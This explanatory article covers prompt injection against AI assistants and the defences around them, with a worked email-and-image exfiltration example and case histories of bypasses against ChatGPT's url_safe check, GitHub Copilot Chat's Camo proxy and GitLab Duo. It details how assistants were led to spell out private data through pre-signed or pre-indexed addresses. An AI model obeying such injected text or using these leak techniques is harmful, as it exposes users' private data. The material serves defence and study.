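# Limiting the damage of prompt injection in AI applications: rendering restrictions, content security policy, user consent and identity scoping

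## What prompt injection does and how applications limit the damage

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the model processes for somebody else, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The indirect form is the greater worry for assistants that read mail and files, because anyone who can email the user can send text to the model without needing an account or access. The name dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered into a web form runs as a database command.

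No known method reliably stops prompt injection, so since 2023 developers of AI applications have limited what a misled model can do. They restrict the images and links an application will load, tell the browser which sources a page may use, ask the user to approve sensitive actions, and narrow the permissions of the tools a model can call.

### How an application builds the text a model reads

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The application around the model assembles that text afresh for every answer. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, usually come first, followed by the conversation up to the user's latest request, and then any documents the application has retrieved. Many assistants can also call tools, such as a web search or a calendar lookup. When the model's output requests a tool, the application runs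 it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, so text written by outsiders can enter several times during one task.

The interfaces that model makers offer to applications label each message by its source (system, user, assistant or tool). Makers train their models to give system messages the most weight and tool results the least, which makes a model less likely to follow a stray instruction in a document. This training does not guarantee that the model will ignore the instruction, because the model still computes its next token from the whole text, including the labels.

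Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". In one of the post's examples, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it, and the model may treat that line as part of its instructions. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts the security term "confused deputy", which means a program with legitimate authority that an attacker tricks into using that authority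 on the attacker's behalf.

### A worked example: one email and one image

Suppose Ana asks her email assistant to summarise today's messages. One is from a stranger, who has hidden a request to any AI assistant below the greeting, in white text on a white background. An assistant that followed the request would end its summary with a small picture and put the day of Ana's next dentist appointment in the picture's web address.

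1. The application collects the day's messages and places them after Ana's request in the text for the model. The stranger's email is among them, and so is a reminder from the dentist.
2. The model writes the summary. If it follows the stranger's request, the summary ends with an image in markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, links and images. The image's address is `pictures.example/dot.png?day=tuesday`, on a placeholder domain that leads nowhere.
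3. The application converts the markdown into web page elements, as it does for headings and bold type. The address is now part of an image element on Ana's page.
4. Ana's browser finds the image element and requests the picture from the server at that address. The request contains everything after the question mark, including the word "tuesday".
5. The server returns one transparent pixel and keeps a record of the request. Whoever runs the server can read the appointment day there.

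Ana sees an ordinary summary. Her browser has worked correctly, since web pages routinely load images from other people's servers. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. This is a zero-click attack because Ana only used the assistant as normal. If the stranger had asked for a link instead of an image, she would have had to click it for the attack to work. A web address can hold much more than a weekday, so the same method could send out a password reset code or a summary of the conversation.

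Many chat applications, like browsers, fetch addresses automatically. They request a link as soon as it appears in a message so that they can show a preview. Embrace The Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*, a blog post with server logs from April 2023, lists such requests from Discord, Slack, Telegram, Skype and Microsoft Teams. A chatbot that posts its answers into one of these applications can leak data through a link even if nobody clicks it.

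### Three conditions for data theft

In his 2025 post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, named three conditions that such thefts have in common. The assistant has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. Ana's assistant met all three conditions.

The theft depends on all of them. Without access to the dentist's reminder, the model would have had nothing to put in the address. If the application had left out mail from strangers, the model would not have received the stranger's request. If the page had not loaded the picture, the word "tuesday" would have stayed on Ana's screen, even though the model had complied.

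In practice, developers mostly try to block the routes by which data can leave. An email assistant that cannot read the user's mail, or can read only mail the user wrote, is of little use, but few people would miss an image from an unknown server. Willison lists seventeen reports of such attacks between April 2023 and June 2025 on products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data took. Closing every route is difficult because any tool that can make a web request can send data out. Users who connect tools from several makers can also bring the three conditions together, even if no single maker did.

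Preventing data from leaving the application also does not stop attacks with other goals. The candidate with the doctored CV needs only a false score. A misled assistant with the right tools could delete files, accept a meeting or buy something without sending secret data anywhere.

Prompt injections seem to aim at unauthorised actions or disruption more often than at data theft. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected 38,675 web pages containing injections. Of these, 32,187 carry text that the AI company Perplexity's systems recorded on real websites, and the rest come from an earlier, partly artificial collection. The goal was exfiltration in 6,887 cases (about 18%), unauthorised actions in 16,707 and disruption of the user's task in 12,995. A defence against data theft alone would therefore leave most of these attacks unaddressed. The counts depend on what one company's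 browser agent read and what its classifiers flagged, so they are a poor guide to exact proportions on the web.

### Why developers do not rely on filters

An alternative is to detect the injection before the model acts on it. Several companies sell or publish filters for this, typically small classifiers trained on known attacks and harmless text. The best test of these filters so far is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group argued that developers usually test defences against a fixed list of old attacks, whereas a real attacker changes the wording until something works. They therefore built a search program that rewrote its attack after each failure, and ran it against four filters. Its success rate exceeded 90% against three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard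 and Google's Model Armor) and reached 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.

The program could see the filter's confidence score after each try, which outsiders would often be unable to see. But people in a competition with more than 500 participants also produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters. Many of the texts that got through looked harmless, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

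Newer models have not removed this trade-off. Chen and colleagues gave sixteen models web pages to classify, half of them containing an injection. GPT-6 Astra scored best overall among the general-purpose models but wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages, so an assistant that reads fifty harmless pages a day would raise about seven false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5%, but its accuracy figures imply that it missed a fifth of the attacks or slightly more. A small detector that the researchers trained scored best overall, although its training examples came from the same collection as the test. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of the harmless pages in HTML, but 5.77% and 7.40% in the two other text formats tested, more than Claude Opus 5.5.

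The same paper shows that injections succeed much more often when an attacker can keep revising them. Across seven AI agents working without a filter, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks in their original wording. After up to 64 attempts, with a program revising the wording each time, they succeeded on 30.66% of tasks for the most resistant agent, Claude Sonnet 5, and 95.41% for the least resistant, Kimi K2. This adaptive test left out the newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra, so it may overstate the risk for those models.

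Rewording an attack can change how any classifier responds to it, but it doesn't change what a fixed rule in ordinary program code does. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine set-ups in which an adaptive attacker tried to get a model to reveal secrets in its system prompt. Each defence that depended on a model's judgement failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks. The two set-ups with a fixed check on the output, which blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

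That result calls for some caution. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the attacks were direct. More importantly, the scoring looked for the secrets as literal strings, much as the filter did, so a secret spelled backwards would have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. The experiment supports using fixed rules as a defence, but it doesn't show that this particular rule is a good one. David C similarly argues that, because the model will sometimes be fooled, designers should concentrate on safeguards outside it that constrain what the system can do, and should avoid language models where the remaining risk is intolerable.

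### Exposure and attacks on the open web

Strangers' text can reach the model in ordinary applications, such as the customer service chatbots that small businesses add to their websites with ready-made plugins. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), accepted at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026, examined 17 of these plugins. In a web archive, the researchers found 10,417 websites using one of them in August 2024 and 17,474 by April 2025. They then installed each plugin on their own test site. Fifteen could automatically collect text from the website to inform the chatbot, and they collected customers' comments along with the owner's product descriptions. Seven inserted this material under the system role, which carries the most authority with models.

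To check whether this happened on live sites, Kaya and colleagues randomly sampled 100 e-commerce sites with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. On the 36 sites that displayed customer reviews on their product pages, the researchers planted no text and asked the chatbots about complaints by particular customers. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews, so 13% of the sampled shops had exposed their chatbots to text that any customer could write. With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%, and the method probably undercounts because some chatbots declined to discuss customers at all. But exposure to untrusted content is only one of Willison's conditions, and a chatbot that only answers product questions gives an attacker little to steal. The risk grows as shops connect tools such as order lookup. In April 2025 the researchers found 144 chatbots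 from the same plugin with active tools.

Evidence about actual attacks has grown in 2026, and most of the injections found so far are crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in a web archive for typical injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Additional sources brought the total to 11,700 pages. The search would miss injections that avoid those phrases. Site operators had placed about four fifths of the injections in the archive themselves, often to disrupt or identify AI programs that copy their content. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest rate at which models followed the injected instructions was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text.

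Google scanned the same public archive and reported similar findings in April 2026. Pranks and attempts to win favourable mentions from AI assistants were common, but Google found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the exfiltration techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious share of the findings still rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also saw no sophisticated campaign, but found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

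Reports from the second half of the year point more clearly to crime. In July the security company Zscaler described websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. By October another security company, Barracuda, had found attacks by email, the channel in Ana's example, in which phishing messages carried hidden instructions for AI assistants along with the usual bait for human readers (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026).

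### Four measures around the model, and a different way to build agents

All four measures work outside the model, and each would act at a different point in Ana's case. A rendering restriction is an application rule that keeps some or all images, links or HTML in a model's answer from loading or appearing. It would apply at step 3, when the application turns markdown into a page. A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser to limit where a page may load images, scripts and other resources from. It would apply at step 4. User consent means that the application asks the user to approve a specific action before carrying it out. It would matter if the stranger had asked the assistant to forward Ana's mail. Identity scoping limits whose account, which data and which actions a tool can use when a model calls it. It could have limited the assistant to the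 messages Ana wanted summarised. None of the four would correct a summary that the stranger had falsified.

Developers can add these measures to an existing general-purpose assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the more demanding approach of building the agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger any consequential action. It describes six patterns. In the simplest, the model only chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. In another, the model settles on a list of tool calls before reading any outside content, so an injected instruction cannot add a new call, although it can still alter the wording of an email that was already on the list. A third splits the work between a model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and a second model that reads such text but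 has no tools. The remaining three process documents in isolation from one another, have the model write a program before it handles the data, or remove the user's prompt from the model's context once it is no longer needed. An agent built in these ways can no longer take on arbitrary tasks. The paper lists user confirmation separately, among the practices that every agent should adopt as far as possible, and warns that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions.

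## ChatGPT: checking web addresses before images and links load

In early 2023 OpenAI's ChatGPT, like Ana's email assistant, let the user's browser load images from any server the model specified. OpenAI first restricted this in December 2023 and has changed the restriction several times since. The method it published in January 2026 compares the complete address with a record of addresses already public on the web.

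### The 2023 reports and how three companies responded

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, noticed the problem at the end of March 2023. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found it independently a few days later, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*. Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* described an attack in which a web page added instructions to any text that a visitor copied from it. When the visitor pasted the text and instructions into ChatGPT, the model's answer leaked data from the conversation through a one-pixel image. Asking ChatGPT to summarise a website prepared for the attack had the same effect, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*.

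Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early April. The company had no bug bounty programme (payments to outsiders who report flaws) at the time, so he corresponded by email and found little interest in a fix. By late July he was writing that OpenAI had "won't fixed" the issue, developers' slang for closing a report without changing anything.

Two other companies had fixed the same flaw by then. Rehberger had reported it to Microsoft on 8 April, after finding that a comment or an advertisement on a web page could make Bing Chat send out other data from that page. Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the problem, according to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. (A post he wrote in 2026 puts the fix in May, but the 2023 timeline is more precise and closer to the event.) As far as he could tell, the main change was a content security policy. It let the browser load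 images from only four Bing domains, which Bing Chat needed for the pictures it generated.

Rehberger reported the flaw in Claude to Anthropic on 12 July 2023, and the company closed the report on 26 July. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* explains that Claude stopped loading markdown images automatically and required the user to click "Show Image" first, which turned a zero-click attack into a one-click attack. Rehberger agreed that the change stopped automatic theft, but he hoped for a better long-term fix because a curious user may well click.

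Both fixes were crude, but neither required anyone to judge individual addresses. Microsoft gave up nearly all outside images, and Anthropic made its users click for every image, even harmless ones. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep showing images from around the web without a click, so it needed a way to tell safe addresses from unsafe ones.

### url_safe, the first address check

OpenAI's first attempt appeared in December 2023. Only a day earlier, Rehberger had demonstrated the theft by sending a consenting volunteer's conversation details to his own server. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, when an answer contained an image, the ChatGPT web page now sent the image's address to an OpenAI checking service called `url_safe`. The page loaded the image only if the service reported that the address was safe.

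OpenAI's server therefore made the decision, but each version of ChatGPT needed its own code on the user's device to request and enforce it. The iPhone app lacked this code in December 2023, so the original attack still worked there, and Rehberger later found the Mac app unprotected too. He guessed that OpenAI had put this step on the user's device for speed, because ChatGPT displays an answer while the model is still writing it. A check on the server, before the answer went out, would have protected every version.

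OpenAI did not publish the rules that `url_safe` applied, so outsiders could study them only by trying addresses, whereas anyone can read a content security policy. Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, including the one for "a" but not the one for "d", and he could see no reason for the difference. He could still use those nine to spell out short words by having ChatGPT load one image per letter, and he sent himself "hi" this way. This was slow, and OpenAI could have spotted it in its records. He suggested limiting each answer to one image or a handful.

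Simon Willison called the fix "half-baked" in a note later collected in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* (Willison, 2024). He expected somebody to get data past the check by hiding it in a file name or a subdomain (the part of an address in front of the main domain name). The security company Tenable later tried to work out what the check considered. Its *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, lists the trustworthiness of the domain, the subdomain, any parameters (the part of the address after a question mark) and the conversation so far. By then the check also covered ordinary links, and ChatGPT left out any link whose address failed.

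### How data left through trusted domains

Trusting a domain makes sense if only its owner sees the requests sent to it, but on many large domains other people can see them too. Microsoft, for example, rents out storage on its Azure cloud service. Each customer gets an address under a Microsoft domain and can log every request sent there. If Ana's assistant had trusted that domain, the stranger could have put the one-pixel picture in rented storage and read the word "tuesday" in the log.

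ChatGPT did trust it. Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in October 2024, along with a second trusted domain whose logs he could read, and presented such bypasses at the Black Hat Europe security conference that year. In August 2025 he published a demonstration, Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, and was surprised that some of the reported bypasses were still open. The possible damage had grown by then because ChatGPT now placed notes on the user's recent conversations in its system prompt, so instructions in a single PDF could extract details from unrelated chats. Zenity Labs, a security research group, described the same route. In its test, `url_safe` rejected an image on an unfamiliar host and accepted one in Azure storage.

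OpenAI could have anticipated this problem, because Willison's notes record two similar cases from late 2023, before `url_safe` existed. Google Bard accepted images only from Google's domains, but Google lets the public run small programs on one of them, and researchers used such a program to collect the data. The writing assistant Writer had allowed a whole content delivery network, where any customer can host files.

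Redirects were a second weakness. Tenable found that addresses on bing.com always passed the check. Bing's search results are bing.com links that redirect to the listed sites, so every site Bing lists has a bing.com address leading to it. Nobody can alter these links, so a model could not append data to them. Tenable got around this by having Bing list a separate page for each letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT then spelled out the data one link at a time. Tenable reported the weakness in December 2024. It was still open when Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) came out, after three months of requests for a status update.

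### The changes of 2025

The sources disagree on when OpenAI closed these gaps. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that OpenAI told Tenable on 11 July 2025 that it had improved the check. Rehberger treated the Azure route as open when he published in August, although he had noticed that the web page no longer visibly called `url_safe`, which suggests that OpenAI had moved the check to its own servers. In 2026, he dated the repair to "around August 2025". But in November 2025 Tenable reported that several of its attacks had also worked with GPT-5, which OpenAI had only released that August. Most likely, OpenAI introduced the changes in stages over the second half of 2025.

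During the same months, researchers showed that data could leak without any image appearing on the user's screen. ChatGPT had gained agents that open web pages by themselves, such as Deep Research, which reads many sources and writes a report. OpenAI's servers make these requests, so restricting what the user's browser may load has no effect on them. Radware's *ShadowLeak* described an email that got Deep Research to put personal data into a web address and open it. The email claimed that the data was public and that the report would be deficient if the agent skipped this step. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) reproduced the general problem on their own test system, where an agent sent out sensitive data after reading instructions in the title or description shown in a link preview.

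OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them. This rule stops the original attack on Ana, which requires the model to write "tuesday" into the address. The security company Radware, which had also found ShadowLeak, showed that the rule was not enough. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened these addresses unchanged, in the order that spelled out the data.

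Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT would then open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat. An attacker can make up 36 addresses in a minute but can't get them into a public index that quickly.

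### Matching the whole address against a public index

Six weeks later OpenAI explained the general method in a blog post and a technical paper. The method is meant to stop an attacker who, like the stranger who wrote to Ana, can get text in front of the model and read some website's request logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) bases the method on the observation that an address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets if it was already public before the conversation and independently of it.

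The method works as follows.

1. A crawler, which is a program that follows links from page to page as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds on the public web. It has no access to conversations, accounts or other personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it and the user sees nothing unusual.
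4. If it is missing, the system treats the address as unverified. It either tells the model to try another website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

The warning, titled "Check this link is safe", states that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. It shows the address and lets the user copy or open it.

The method works only if the crawler is independent of users' chats. If its records also included addresses from those chats, an address containing Ana's data could enter the list the first time a model wrote it, and would then pass the check the second time.

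Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT when a museum opens. The museum's site is reputable, so a domain check would accept it. The table compares how the two kinds of check would handle three addresses on that site.

| Address | What it is | Check on the domain | Check on the whole address |
|---|---|---|---|
| `museum.example/visit` | The public page with opening hours | Loads | Loads |
| `museum.example/visit?note=tuesday` | The same page, with Ana's appointment day added by a misled model | Loads | Model looks elsewhere, or Ana sees a warning |
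| `museum.example/booking/7f3k` | The page for a ticket Ana has bought | Loads | Model looks elsewhere, or Ana sees a warning |

The second address fails the check because no public page had linked to it. The system does not have to recognise "tuesday" as private or detect the attack, so the address would also fail if the model had scrambled the word first.

Checking the whole address also deals with the two weaknesses of `url_safe`. An attacker can still rent storage on a trusted domain, but an address there that contains Ana's data will not be in the records. A listed address may redirect to an attacker's site, but the model could not have added anything to it, so the attacker learns only that someone opened that link. OpenAI rejects lists of trusted sites partly because of redirects and partly because people visit far more of the web than any such list could cover.

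OpenAI named the measure Safe Url in March 2026. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) says that it also covers the pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and the searches and page visits of Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs inside a conversation have a similar safeguard. They run in a closed environment that detects unexpected outgoing connections and asks the user about them. OpenAI presents all of this as a backstop and says that most attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses, though it also reproduces a 2025 email that succeeded in half of the tests.

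OpenAI makes fairly modest claims for the check, which is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking the user's data through the address itself. It does not ensure that the page at that address is truthful or free of injected instructions, or prevent a site from deceiving the user.

### What the check costs users

Ana's ticket in the third row of the table is a false alarm. The check stops her legitimate booking page because its address, like one that carries stolen data, is new or made for one person. Other harmless addresses will fail for the same reason, such as those of an article published after the crawler's last visit, a parcel-tracking page, a document shared by a private link, or a search with several filters.

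OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car nearby. ChatGPT has information that the user lives in London, so it offers a link to a car-search site with the city's name in the address. The link is helpful, but following it also reveals to the site where the user lives. If the crawler has visited the site's London page, the address will pass the check. A link containing the user's postcode and budget might be more useful, but it would probably fail.

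OpenAI argues that strict lists of trusted sites produce frequent warnings, which "can train people to click through prompts without thinking." Its own method has the same problem to a lesser degree. A crawler covers much more of the web than a hand-maintained list, so ordinary articles and public images should rarely cause a warning. The model can also avoid a warning by finding the same information on another site, but that doesn't help a user who wants a particular page. OpenAI's post gives no figures on how often legitimate addresses fail the check or how often people open unverified links anyway.

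The warning also helps only if the user can judge it. Ana might notice her appointment day at the end of an address, but she would have more trouble recognizing an encoded version, which looks like the random strings in many harmless links. Both the Bing Chat demonstration of 2023 and ShadowLeak had the model encode the data before sending it. Safe Url is supposed to show the user the information that would be sent, which is more useful than the address alone if the system can make it readable.

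### What can still leak

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called the new method a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex, but said that the problem remains unsolved. The main gap is that a model that can't write data into an address can still leak data through its choice of which address to open. Rehberger described this gap in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper. An attacker whose website already has 36 pages in the index can assign one to each letter and digit, and a larger site allows a larger code.

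Opening one of *N* listed pages reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among 36 pages gives about five bits, or one letter or digit. A choice among 1,000 pages gives about ten bits, enough for three digits, so a six-digit login code would take two requests. A long email would take hundreds or thousands, and each request is another chance for the model to make a mistake or for OpenAI to notice. The check therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets. It offers the least protection when the attacker wants a yes-or-no answer, such as whether Ana's mail mentions a job offer, because a single request can reveal it.

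Rehberger proposed that ChatGPT should not fetch the same address twice in one session, or should keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it. Either measure would make it harder to spell a word with a repeated letter. An attacker could get around this by preparing a separate set of pages for each position in the word, as Radware had already done to keep its letters in order. Ten characters would then require 360 listed pages instead of 36, which is more work, but anyone with a large website could manage it. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode goes further by restricting what the assistant can request at all, as does a limit that Willison (2026) describes on the links Claude's web fetch tool may follow.

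A more ordinary risk is that some part of ChatGPT will not use the check. Rehberger points out that developers at a large company may not know such a safeguard exists when they build a new feature. Similarly, the phone and Mac apps had lacked `url_safe` because each program needed its own code.

The index rule has an exception for addresses that come from the user. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of that chat. This is reasonable when Ana types an address herself, but less so when she pastes in someone else's text, as the victims of Samoilenko's attack did.

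Something similar may explain a finding that the security company Permiso reported in *ChatGPhish* in May 2026. Permiso added instructions to web pages and then used a Firefox feature that passes the current page to ChatGPT for a summary. The summaries ended with images that loaded automatically from an outside server. If ChatGPT received the page's text as part of the user's message, it may have treated the image addresses as if the user had supplied them, though Permiso does not establish this. The addresses were fixed in advance and contained nothing from the conversation, but loading the images still gave the server the reader's IP address, some details of the browser and the time ChatGPT produced the answer.

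Permiso also got ChatGPT to display a false security alert with a working link, and a QR code that would open a site of the attacker's choice on the victim's phone. Neither needs private data in its address, so a check designed to keep such data from leaking does little to stop them. OpenAI could not reproduce Permiso's first report. It classed the second, more detailed report as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an issue someone else had reported.

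## GitHub Copilot Chat and GitLab Duo: removing images and links from answers

Instead of checking every address, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, a developer can remove images or links from the model's answers altogether. GitHub and GitLab, two websites where programmers store and discuss code, restricted their assistants in this way in 2025, after a researcher had used them to extract private code. The assistants, GitHub Copilot Chat and GitLab Duo, met Willison's three conditions: they could read a programmer's private projects, they could also read public projects, where strangers can propose changes and leave comments, and they could send data out through images and links in their answers.

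### What each restriction blocks and what readers lose

The table lists the main options for displaying a model's answer, starting with the strictest.

| Rule | What it stops | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Show the markdown as plain text | All automatic loading, and all clickable links | Tables, headings and formatted code, as well as images and links |
| Drop images | Zero-click leaks through images | Diagrams, charts and screenshots |
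| Drop links | One-click leaks | Citations and links to sources |
| Show a link's full address, but don't make it clickable | Stray clicks, and labels that hide the real address | Convenience, since the reader has to copy the address |
| Allow only trusted domains | Requests to any other domain | Images and sources from the rest of the web |

Developers can combine these rules, and many are stricter with images than with links because images load without a click. Removing only links would leave the more dangerous route open.

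How much users lose when images and links are removed depends on what they use the assistant for. A programmer who asks what a function does will rarely need an image. Losing links is worse for people who use an assistant for research, because models make mistakes and readers can't easily check the answers without links to sources.

Amazon nevertheless chose to drop links. In December 2023 Rehberger found that an uploaded file could make Amazon Q for Business, an assistant for companies, display a "Sign In" link whose address contained a summary of the user's messages. He reported it on 4 December, and Amazon deployed a fix worldwide on 29 December, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*. After the fix, Amazon Q printed "[URL not displayed]" in place of an address, and Microsoft 365 Chat did much the same at the time. Showing the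 full address would have kept the sources visible and revealed that "Sign In" led to an unfamiliar site, but users would still have had to notice.

Google's Gemini assistant does not display images from external addresses, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Gemini keeps links, but checks them against Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious ones with the words "suspicious link removed". The security company Checkmarx points out in *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* that an attacker can get around this check by registering a new domain, because Safe Browsing only catches sites it has already identified as malicious.

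Another option is to have users confirm a link's destination before it opens. Google Colab, a service for writing and running code in the browser, shows a confirmation page when a user clicks a link from Gemini. Embrace The Red found that links to Google's own domains skipped this page, so an injected link could still take someone straight to a Google Meet video call.

### GitHub Copilot Chat and the image proxy

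Rehberger reported the first data leak through images in Copilot Chat in February 2024. It affected the extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. A comment in a source file could make the assistant add an image whose address contained information from the conversation. GitHub replied in March that the report was valid and that it was already tracking the problem. It confirmed a fix on 12 June.

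Accounts of that fix differ. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, the extension seemed to have stopped displaying markdown images altogether. Willison wrote in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub had disabled only images from untrusted domains. Vulners' *GitHub*, an undated database entry about a Copilot bug report, also describes a rule that allows images from trusted domains, and dialogs that warn users about links, but it may concern a different bug report.

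Copilot Chat still displayed images from trusted domains in 2025, at least on GitHub's website. GitHub's content security policy let the browser load images only from domains that GitHub owned. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, found a way to get data out through one of those domains.

That domain belongs to Camo, GitHub's image proxy. Programmers often put pictures from other websites into their project descriptions, and Camo lets GitHub show these without readers' browsers contacting those sites. It works in three steps.

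1. When someone saves a text containing an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a new one on Camo's domain.
2. GitHub adds a cryptographic signature to the new address. Outsiders can't produce a valid signature themselves.
3. When a browser requests the picture, Camo checks the signature. If it is valid, Camo fetches the picture from its original host and passes it on.

The signature requirement would have stopped the attack on Ana. A model that wrote "tuesday" into an image address could not have produced the matching signature, so Camo would have refused to fetch the image.

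Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that Mayraz avoided the need for new signatures by having GitHub sign a separate image address for every letter and symbol in advance. He then hid the list in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) using GitHub's invisible comments. When another user asked Copilot Chat about the pull request, the assistant displayed the images in the order that spelled out the user's data. Camo fetched each image from Mayraz's server, where he could read the sequence. Radware used the same idea against ChatGPT a few months later.

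Caching images, as Rehberger later proposed for ChatGPT, would not have hidden repeated letters from the attacker, because Mayraz had Copilot add a new random number to the end of each image address and Camo still accepted the signature.

Copilot Chat has the same permissions as the person using it, so the attack could expose anything that person could read. In his tests, Mayraz extracted the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. He also had Copilot search the victim's code for cloud access keys and send him the result.

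GitHub responded by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. It told Legit Security that it had fixed the flaw as of 14 August 2025, and Legit Security published its report in October. GitHub seems to have made no announcement of its own, so the date and the description of the change both come from that report. The change did not address links, and an earlier version of Mayraz's attack had put private code into a link that the victim had to click.

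### GitLab Duo and the address check

Mayraz had found a similar flaw in GitLab Duo a few months earlier, and Legit Security reported it on 12 February 2025. Duo followed instructions hidden in source code, comments and descriptions of proposed changes. Like Copilot Chat, it could read everything its user could. In Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, a user asks an ordinary question about a file in a public project. Duo then reads a change in one of the user's private projects, encodes the code and adds it to an image address.

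GitLab was already cleaning Duo's answers with DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes dangerous elements from HTML. It is mainly meant to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs on someone else's web page. DOMPurify keeps images, links and forms by default because they are normal parts of a page. Duo's cleaned answers could therefore still send private code to an attacker's server.

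GitLab's fix added a separate address check to the chat window. GitLab (2025) released it on 7 April, more than six weeks before Legit Security published the attack. The check exempts GitLab's documentation site and the domain of the GitLab installation in use, which matters because many companies run their own installations. The developers also exempted gitlab.com for the time being.

Willison (2025), in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, identifies the function GitLab added as `isRelativeUrlWithoutEmbeddedUrls()`. A relative address, such as `/projects/42`, contains no domain name, so the browser looks for it on the current site. Judging by its name, the function accepts a relative address unless it contains a complete one. That exception guards against pages that redirect visitors to whatever address follows the question mark in a link.

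Legit Security reports that the patch stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside GitLab. It says GitLab also fixed the prompt injection, but does not explain how. No known method reliably prevents prompt injection, so the address check is safer to rely on. However, the check treats a link to a programming language's official manual the same as a link to a stranger's server.

### Why cleaning must come before display

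Duo's second fault concerned timing. Like most chat applications, it showed each answer while the model was still generating it. Mayraz noticed that a word changed style just after it appeared, and concluded that Duo was converting unfinished markdown into HTML.

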